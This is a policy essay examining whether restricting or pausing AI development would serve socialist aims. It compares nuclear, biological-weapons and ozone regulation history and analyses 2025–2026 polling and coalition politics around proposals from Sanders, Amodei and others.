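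When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it saw atomic energy as more than a weapon. It expected the technology to "cause profound changes in our present way of life", as many people now expect of AI. Congress chose a state monopoly, and a future Congress with similar hopes and fears about AI might do the same. But it also listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the law's aims, and the monopoly did not spread to other industries. Later in 1946, President Truman lifted most of the remaining wartime price controls.

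Congress soon began to undo the monopoly. By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon, so the United States was no longer the only country with atomic power, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*. A new law that year let the Commission license commercial reactors, though the government kept title to the fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. Ten years later, with support from both parties, Congress let companies own the fuel as well. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) said that compulsory federal ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry, but that the government would keep the control it needed.

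| Law | Who could own fissile material | Who owned the main plants that made it | Who could own power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Government | Government | Government |
| 1954 | Government, though licensed companies could use it | Government | Licensed companies |
| 1964 | Licensed companies as well as government | Government | Licensed companies |

The government also owned the uranium enrichment business until 1998. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is 3 to 5 percent in most reactor fuel and usually about 90 percent in a bomb. Officials could therefore let companies own reactor fuel without letting them own anything close to bomb material, and inspectors could use instruments to tell the two apart.

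AI has no equivalent measurement. A model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into the bank, and tests for dangerous abilities are much less reliable than tests of uranium. Officials could set a very low limit on training compute, as MIRI proposes, but that would forbid many harmless models. If they have no better way to separate useful models from dangerous ones, the state monopoly of 1946 may be a better guide to AI than the private ownership of 1964.

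Private nuclear power also needed public help. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability. They had to buy all the insurance the market offered, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Nate Soares would presumably say that this subsidized risk.

The Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics thought it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. A government that owned an AI laboratory and also supervised it would have the same conflict.

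No private American owner has built a nuclear bomb, and the worst accident at an American commercial plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation. But AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, each year by rejecting nuclear power or regulating it too heavily. Free-market critics are therefore right that licensing can come close to a ban, though in the United States it did so while private companies owned most reactors.

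### Reactors and germs in the Soviet Union

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a safety test. State organizations had designed, built and operated it. Inserting the control rods was supposed to stop the reaction, but a design flaw meant it could briefly speed the reaction up. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983 and had not properly warned the crew. The reactor also lacked the strong containment building that Western plants usually had. The test began many hours late because an electricity controller in Kiev wanted the plant's power for longer.

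About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people. UN agencies later estimated that radiation might kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, though other estimates are much higher. No shareholder profited from the neglect, but officials had to meet production targets and keep secrets, and nobody outside the state could make them fix the reactor.

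A democratic socialist can fairly object that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship. France is a better example of what they want, since its mostly state-owned utility has run dozens of reactors for decades without a comparable accident. The Fukushima plant, which melted down in 2011, was privately run, and an inquiry for Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator. Independent scrutiny seems to have mattered more than who owned the plant.

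The Soviet biological weapons program is harder to reconcile with the argument that profit makes people reckless, because no private company was involved. The United States also had a state-run program, which President Nixon ended in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work, partly under cover of civilian biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

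The American and Soviet biological weapons programs were both state-owned, so ownership cannot explain why only one stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later defected, said he had believed that the Americans were also cheating. Fear of a rival was enough to keep the work going, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no routine inspections that might have reduced that fear. An AI treaty without inspections could fail in the same way, even if every laboratory were publicly owned.

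State planning did not make the ozone treaty easier to enforce. Negotiators gave the Soviet Union an exception for CFC plants already in its five-year plan. By 1998 Russia had half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, a ruling by the treaty's members, records that Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 before closing CFC production in December 2000. Foreign donors provided $26.2 million, mostly to compensate seven producers, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Russia was no longer socialist by then, so this is only indirect evidence about public ownership.

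### The spread of nuclear weapons

Some supporters of an AI pause see nuclear arms control as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its international inspectors, as one of the strongest precedents. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the treaty did not work. There were five recognized nuclear states when it was ratified, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article argues that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that inspections had little to do with it.

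Four countries have joined the original five nuclear powers, but it is slightly unfair to count all four against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty took effect in 1970. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. American protection probably explains part of the difference, but the treaty also made it harder to build a bomb in secret.

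Such a record may not be good enough for AI. The world has survived with nine nuclear states, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that let even one country build it would have failed. This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty, but it is not a reason to expect socialism, since states own all nine nuclear arsenals and several of those states have capitalist economies.

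The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier American proposal, was closer to a global halt. Under it, an international authority would have owned or managed all atomic activities that could threaten world security. Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, presented this plan for public ownership, and the socialist Soviet Union rejected it. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In this case, each government's attitude to public ownership depended more on its military position than on its economic system.

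### How far AI differs

AI would be harder to restrict than CFCs. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product and a small part of a refrigerator's cost, so customers could afford a substitute. AI companies have far more money at stake, and a business that wants a more capable model can't buy a safe equivalent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for developing countries. It adds that AI is moving faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

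The lack of consensus about AI may matter less than this suggests. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the treaty, and Maxwell and Briscoe think public fear of the hole drove the negotiations. A frightening AI accident might have a similar effect, though the OpenAI hacks have not yet led to a binding treaty.

If Matthew Barnett is right to compare AI with electricity, a pause would also cost far more than any of these restrictions did. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 1954 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power now supplies only about a fifth of American electricity. If the forecasts for AI are right, both private companies and a government that owned the laboratories would have more reason to resist a pause. Soviet officials covered up an anthrax leak for 13 years, although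 they had much less to gain.

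## Who supports restricting AI

Whether AI restrictions help socialists win power today depends on who wants the restrictions and what else those people want, which the record of other technologies cannot show. A pause has supporters among American voters of both parties. Politicians and activists are harder to sort, and socialists have made some of the harshest attacks on the campaign for a slowdown.

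### Polls on pausing AI

Most Americans favored a pause before Senator Sanders proposed one. In 2023 YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent would support pausing some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording of the question. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), by the polling firm Verasight, reported that 67 percent favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". An October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proved safe.

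In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). "No regulation" would put no new duties on developers and hold users responsible for any crimes. A "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. "Guardrails" would require developers to build in safety measures, including ones to stop AI from evading human control.

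In September, the left-leaning firm Data for Progress polled likely voters on a bill that Sanders and Representative Casar had just announced. The bill would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported it.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Policy | For | Against | Democrats for | Independents for | Republicans for |
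|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban, if the alternative is no regulation | 63% | 17% | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Temporary ban, if the alternative is guardrails | 21% | 66% | 26% | 19% | 18% |
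| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 72% | 70% | 63% |

Support for the ban fell by two-thirds when voters could have guardrails instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the earlier support more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. It found the same pattern for local data centers, which 57 percent would ban if the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38 percent would ban if the alternative was data centers with guardrails. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

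The poll shows that few voters want a ban for its own sake, but it provides little evidence about how many would want one if they thought guardrails would fail. The question describes guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control. Supporters of a pause want one because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. A voter who shared their doubts could still sensibly choose guardrails over a ban, because the question assumes the guardrails would work.

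The Data for Progress question has a different problem, which is that it combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who liked only one of them had to accept or reject both. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October study of superintelligence alone, in which over half of US voters opposed letting companies build it. A much larger share, 82 percent of likely voters, agreed with the AI Policy Institute's softer statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, so the 82 percent figure probably overstates how many would back a law.

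*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September for the Associated Press by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The poll did not ask about a pause, but it has the best sample of the polls discussed here because NORC recruits its panel by random selection, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up to take online surveys. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, a wider gap than in any of the pause polls.

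Age patterns differ between polls, which is a reason not to read too much into such results. In the NORC poll, people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than people over 60. But when the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 73 percent of those over 65 were more concerned, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Either young people dislike the speed of a technology they otherwise find exciting, or many respondents have not thought much about AI and are reacting to the wording.

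Party also affects the answers, for reasons that have little to do with views on capitalism. The AI Policy Institute asked about government safety testing and told respondents that critics feared it would give the government too much influence over private companies. The testing was supported by 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. If views on free enterprise had decided the answers, Republicans should have been more reluctant than Democrats. The most likely explanation is that President Trump would be in charge of the testing, though the institute also presented it as a matter of national security, which tends to appeal to Republicans.

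### The 69 percent who would take half the companies' stock

Sanders has also claimed majority support for his plan to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, writing on X that "69% of Americans support my bill". His post shared a CNBC report on a Verasight survey. The figure does come from that survey, but the question did not name Sanders's bill.

Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and split them at random into two groups. It told 849 of them that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". It told the other 841 that Bernie Sanders had proposed this. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the results:

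| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 21% | 48% | 20% | 12% |
| Bernie Sanders | 24% | 40% | 21% | 15% |

The 69 percent comes from the group that did not know whose bill it was; support was 64 percent in the group that did. With about 850 people in each group, a five-point difference could easily be chance. The difference was bigger among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts their support at 59 percent without the senator's name and 48 percent with it. Each of those figures probably comes from fewer than 400 people, so the true effect of his name could be much larger or smaller than 11 points.

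Either figure is remarkable for a plan that would take half of several large companies without paying for it. But the survey didn't tell respondents that shareholders would get no compensation or give them any argument against the plan, and the results show no "not sure" option for this question. On questions that had one, a third of respondents were unsure why AI companies propose regulation, and 35 percent were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say on safety. If a third had also said they were unsure about the stock transfer, support would probably have been closer to 50 percent than 69. The survey also began on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so few people can have had time to think about it. Nearly half of the sample only "somewhat" supported it.

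Another Verasight survey that month let people pick as many AI policies as they wanted from a list. According to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular was a tax that would pay for a dividend, at 39.9 percent, and 8.7 percent wanted the government to do nothing. People usually pick fewer policies from a list than they approve of when asked about each one separately, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Still, well under half of respondents chose even the most popular policy, which was redistributive but would leave the companies with their owners.

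Sharing AI's wealth and restricting AI are both popular, but that does not show that the public sees them as parts of one program. Suppose 68 percent of a population want a pause and 69 percent want the stock transfer. At least 37 percent must then want both, even if supporters of each policy tend to oppose the other, because the two groups add up to 137 percent of the population. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 47 percent would hold both. To find a connection, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and find that more than 47 percent want both.

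Even a strong connection between support for the two policies would describe their supporters without showing that one policy implies the other. Americans who own trucks are more likely to own guns, but owning a truck does not commit anyone to owning a gun. A voter who distrusts big technology companies might like both policies for that reason, while someone who fears extinction might like only the pause.

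The party figures suggest that people distinguish between safety rules and public ownership. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to support the pause and the ban on superintelligence, and 5 points more likely to prefer guardrails to no regulation. For the stock transfer with no sponsor named, the gap was 23 points. These figures come from different pollsters and samples, but the difference between the gaps is large, as one would expect if public ownership divides the parties more than safety rules do.

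### The politics of people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety lean further left than the voters who agree with them. Many came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time. In repeated surveys of that movement by the research group Rethink Priorities, around seven in ten respondents were on the left or center-left, and only a few percent were on the right. The company AE Studio also found very few conservatives when it surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, and it then tried to interest conservatives in the subject.

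People can be on the left without wanting to replace capitalism. LessWrong, the website where much of the debate about AI risk began, polled its readers in 2014. Social democrats were the largest group, but about a quarter called themselves libertarians, many times more than the number who chose communism. The poll covered the website's readers rather than professional researchers, and the field has grown enormously since then. But a movement with that many libertarians in its early audience is unlikely to have a hidden commitment to socialism.

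Safety advocates' lean to the left could still influence what they propose. A group of social democrats may overlook the burden a rule would put on small businesses, or may turn to the state before considering insurers and courts. Nate Soares's libertarian case for a halt is partly a response to this concern. However, the proposals are better evidence than their supporters' opinions, and none of the leading ones would transfer a company to public ownership.

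PauseAI and PauseAI US, a separate American organization, describe a mixed membership that agrees on one demand, a pause. This narrow focus is partly tactical, because a small movement would lose some members each time it took a position on another issue, such as taxes or immigration. It also means the groups have no mandate to bargain for public ownership on their members' behalf.

### Politicians for and against a pause

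The alliance for restricting AI includes politicians who disagree on most other issues. After Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium in March 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, expressed sympathy with their concerns. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and the billionaire Richard Branson signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence in autumn 2025.

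In 2025 Hawley, a conservative who distrusts large technology companies, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced AI systems for government evaluation. It would also have asked officials to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization. Hawley seems to have meant nationalization as a security measure. The bill supports the view that fear of AI can lead people toward state ownership even if they are not socialists.

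Leading Democrats have been more cautious than Hawley. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that none embraced it and about half did not reply. Almost nobody criticized it either. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before moving on to electricity.

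The same politicians are much bolder about data centers. A Fox News poll that Otterbein and Thompson cite found that 70 percent of voters would oppose an AI data center in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium on new ones. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause, and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee in Ohio, wanted a conditional moratorium. Most of this opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise rather than danger to humanity, so counting everyone who opposes data centers as a supporter of AI safety would badly exaggerate the movement's strength.

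William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, in part by appealing to voters' fears about data centers. In September, according to Common Dreams, he called for pausing both AI development and data center construction, and said OpenAI and Anthropic would never slow down while they had to compete for market share. His nomination is some evidence that opposing AI helps the left win office. But a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan also wanted to halt data center construction, so support for restrictions was not limited to the left.

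Neither party has much of an advantage on AI nationally. In the NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better. Voters who trust neither party on AI might be open to a socialist who talks convincingly about rogue AI, but they might be just as open to a Republican. One Democratic pollster told Axios he worried that Vice President JD Vance would be the first major presidential candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to back a data center moratorium.

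### The charge that a slowdown serves the companies

Several socialists were furious when Dario Amodei and three other AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that AI safety is not a socialist program. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), Andre Damon accepts that powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of profit-seeking companies. But he thinks the companies and the government were using a real warning to tie AI to American military power and put it beyond democratic control. He calls Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the laboratories "a form of self-policing", because the laboratories would choose the evaluators. He even lists Sanders, along with Bannon and Musk, among those who had helped the campaign.

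The World Socialist Web Site is a small Trotskyist publication that often attacks Sanders, so its views are poor evidence of what the wider left thinks. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine much closer to the Democratic Party, made a similar complaint the same day. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that panic leads to bad policy and that the government could use existing laws. They point out that Amodei wanted the largest firms to be allowed to coordinate their pace, which they call "cartelization". They suggest that the real reason for the slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money.

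David Sacks agrees with them about the companies' motives but about little else. He called Amodei's September appeal a bid for regulatory capture and said the same of the legislation Amodei outlined in November. In a June Verasight poll of Americans, 43 percent likewise said AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves by favoring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9 percent said the companies do so mainly to protect the public.

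Regulation can favor large firms without anyone intending it. Suppose that testing a frontier model costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a new company that takes in $100 million, and investors may decide not to back the new company. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting companies below a certain size or paying for the tests, and the rules that Amodei favors would apply only to frontier developers. That limit helps small companies until one of them tries to build a frontier model, which is when the established companies would most want protection from competition.

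The evidence on motives is mixed. A slowdown would let Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on training while still selling their existing models. But Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation started the September alarm, gave up stock he had not yet received and said he was leaving the industry, so he would gain nothing if the companies acted as a cartel. Sam Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, citing safety. Whether the delay was a sacrifice or safety was a convenient excuse depends on how eager investors were for the shares.

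Damon's more specific complaint, that the evaluators would replace binding rules, was plausible in September but is less so now. Amodei's November outline would let officials block risky training, so "self-policing" no longer describes his plan well, though a reader can still object that a company is helping to write its own rules.

A critic can't easily accuse the same proposal of both socialism and regulatory capture, because socialism would usually take profits and control away from private owners, while capture protects them. Someone who makes both charges against a testing law has to explain how the same clause would both take property from shareholders and enrich them. A critic can consistently make the two charges against different proposals, as Sacks did when he attacked public shares in AI companies in June and the companies' safety plans in September.

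Socialists and libertarians could both oppose a proposal for the government to take a small stake in the leading AI companies and then protect them from competition. Private owners would benefit, and the state would own part of the industry. Adam Thierer would call such an arrangement state corporatism. Wimbish and Dayen suspect something like this. When Amodei told a television interviewer that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI, they took it as a request for taxpayers' money. But the objectionable parts would be the stake and the protection, which a pause or a testing law does not include.

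Regulatory capture doesn't necessarily make a rule useless. The ozone treaty was useful even though DuPont gained from it. The best way to tell a useful slowdown from a cartel is to look at its terms. A cartel restricts output to raise prices, so an agreement would be suspicious if it let companies discuss prices or divide up customers, bound new companies more tightly than old ones, or let the companies pick their own inspectors. An agreement that only limited how fast everyone could train stronger models, and let outsiders check compliance, would be harder to explain as a way of making money.

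### Who would write the details of a pause

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, published *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026, a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the data center moratorium. He argued that supporters of a pause may have more to fear from its other supporters than from its opponents. He addressed safety advocates and concluded that they should oppose a pause even if they cared only about catastrophic risk.

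According to Leicht, the politicians most interested in an AI pause come from the populist left and the populist right, an alliance he calls a horseshoe because the two ends nearly meet. Ideas that appeal to both Sanders and Hawley, such as caps on credit card interest, have rarely become law because moderates in both parties avoid them. He concludes that a pause could pass Congress only with a much larger coalition, including people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment and the power of technology companies.

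Nearly all of those groups have bigger lobbies and more voters than the people worried about extinction, so safety advocates would be the easiest to disappoint when the final bill required compromises. They might get a halt to construction without limits on what laboratories do internally, or a pause without effective controls on exports. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries and would not wait years for a treaty. But without a treaty, Leicht thinks, the chips, money and researchers would move abroad, and AI development would resume in places where American voters had no influence over it. A pause on those terms could be worse for safety than no pause.

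The March bill fits this prediction well because it lists economic conditions but does not limit training in existing data centers. If Leicht is right, safety advocates who join a broad coalition may help pass somebody else's economic program. This is the best argument that supporting AI safety could advance left-wing policies in practice. Leicht does not make the argument in those terms, and the groups that outvoted the safety advocates would include conservatives who dislike technology companies for their own reasons.

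Later events fit the prediction less well. Senator Bernie Sanders attached no wealth-sharing condition to the pause he announced in September, and his office says the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. So far, the safety part of his program has become more distinct as he has worked on it. A better test of the prediction will come if the bill nears a vote and its sponsors need to trade clauses for support.

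Leicht also thought that a radical demand for a pause could not make milder proposals look reasonable, because there were none for moderates to adopt. When the moratorium appeared, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea, with insults like "idiocy". By November Amodei had outlined a milder version, with short waits between generations of models. It is hard to say whether the demand for a pause helped to produce this or the OpenAI hacks did.

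His claim about voters also needs qualifying. In Verasight's June survey, 47 percent of adults were very concerned about AI causing job losses, and 46 percent were very concerned about AI that humans could no longer control or shut down. More than half were very concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If these answers are sincere, about as many people care about dangerous AI as about jobs. But the safety movement lacks the labor movement's organization, including its unions, dues and decades of lobbying experience.

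That gap is a reason to seek an alliance with labor, as Leigh Phillips urged in Jacobin. Unions can offer money, experienced negotiators and members in every congressional district. The public seems ready for such an alliance. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to NORC's September poll thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A slowdown would help with both aims by giving workers more time to find new jobs and researchers more time to make the systems safe.

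The alliance between unions and safety advocates would end once somebody made one of them a better offer. A union could reasonably accept a company's promise of generous retraining and a share of the savings from automation, even if the AI doing the work was dangerous. Safety advocates could accept a provably safe AI that put most union members out of work. Some unions would oppose the alliance from the start, since building data centers employs many electricians. Leicht's warning also applies, because the union would probably be the stronger partner.

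An alliance between unions and safety advocates would not have to be socialist, even if it succeeded. American unions mostly bargain with private employers, and when those employers automate, unions usually want notice, pay and retraining. A law that combined an AI pause with a job guarantee would be social democratic. It would be socialist only if the alliance also demanded public ownership, and safety advocates would have no safety reason to agree to that unless they believed a public owner would be more careful.

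Leicht's own plan avoids large coalitions. He would start with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a closely supervised market of independent auditors, and only then decide which problems need stronger rules. He thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies in democracies lead it and each advance needs huge, visible data centers. Someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive within two or three years will find this plan too slow. The plan also relies on private competition to check power, so it too depends on a view of capitalism, one that most of the left would dispute.

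### Three tests of neutrality

Safety advocates often say they are neutral about the economic system. They could mean that their reasons do not depend on a view of capitalism, that their policies do not favor any economic group, or that their supporters come from across the political spectrum. Political philosophers have long distinguished between the first two. John Rawls wanted governments to aim for neutrality between citizens' ideas of a good life, but thought they could not make their policies affect everyone equally.

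A reason for restricting AI is neutral about ownership if it would apply equally to a laboratory owned by the state or by its employees. Soares's argument about reckless risk is neutral in this sense, as is the statement, which 82 percent of likely voters agreed with, that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control. Sanders's warnings about losing control are also neutral, but his complaint about oligarchs is not.

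No serious restriction on AI would be economically neutral. A halt to frontier training would hurt shareholders who had paid for future models, chipmakers, construction workers and people waiting for medicines that AI might have discovered. It would help workers whose jobs were next in line for automation, and perhaps companies whose existing models would face no stronger rivals. A testing law would cost new companies more, relative to their size, than established ones. Advocates who claim that their proposals have no economic consequences are wrong, and it would be more honest to say who would lose and whether anyone should compensate them. But nearly every law makes some people richer and others poorer, and a halt would not give the public what shareholders lost.

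Republican and Democratic voters support restricting AI at fairly similar rates. Sixty-three percent of Republicans supported the pause and superintelligence ban that two progressives had proposed, only 9 points fewer than Democrats. The professionals and the members of Congress who have sponsored a halt are much less politically balanced. Of the three kinds of neutrality, neutrality among supporters is the easiest to lose, because it can change while the text of a bill stays the same. Adding Sanders's name to the stock transfer seems to have lowered support by about 11 points among Republicans who would not otherwise have known whose plan it was. If he remains the best-known advocate of a pause, Republican voters may come to see it as his policy too.
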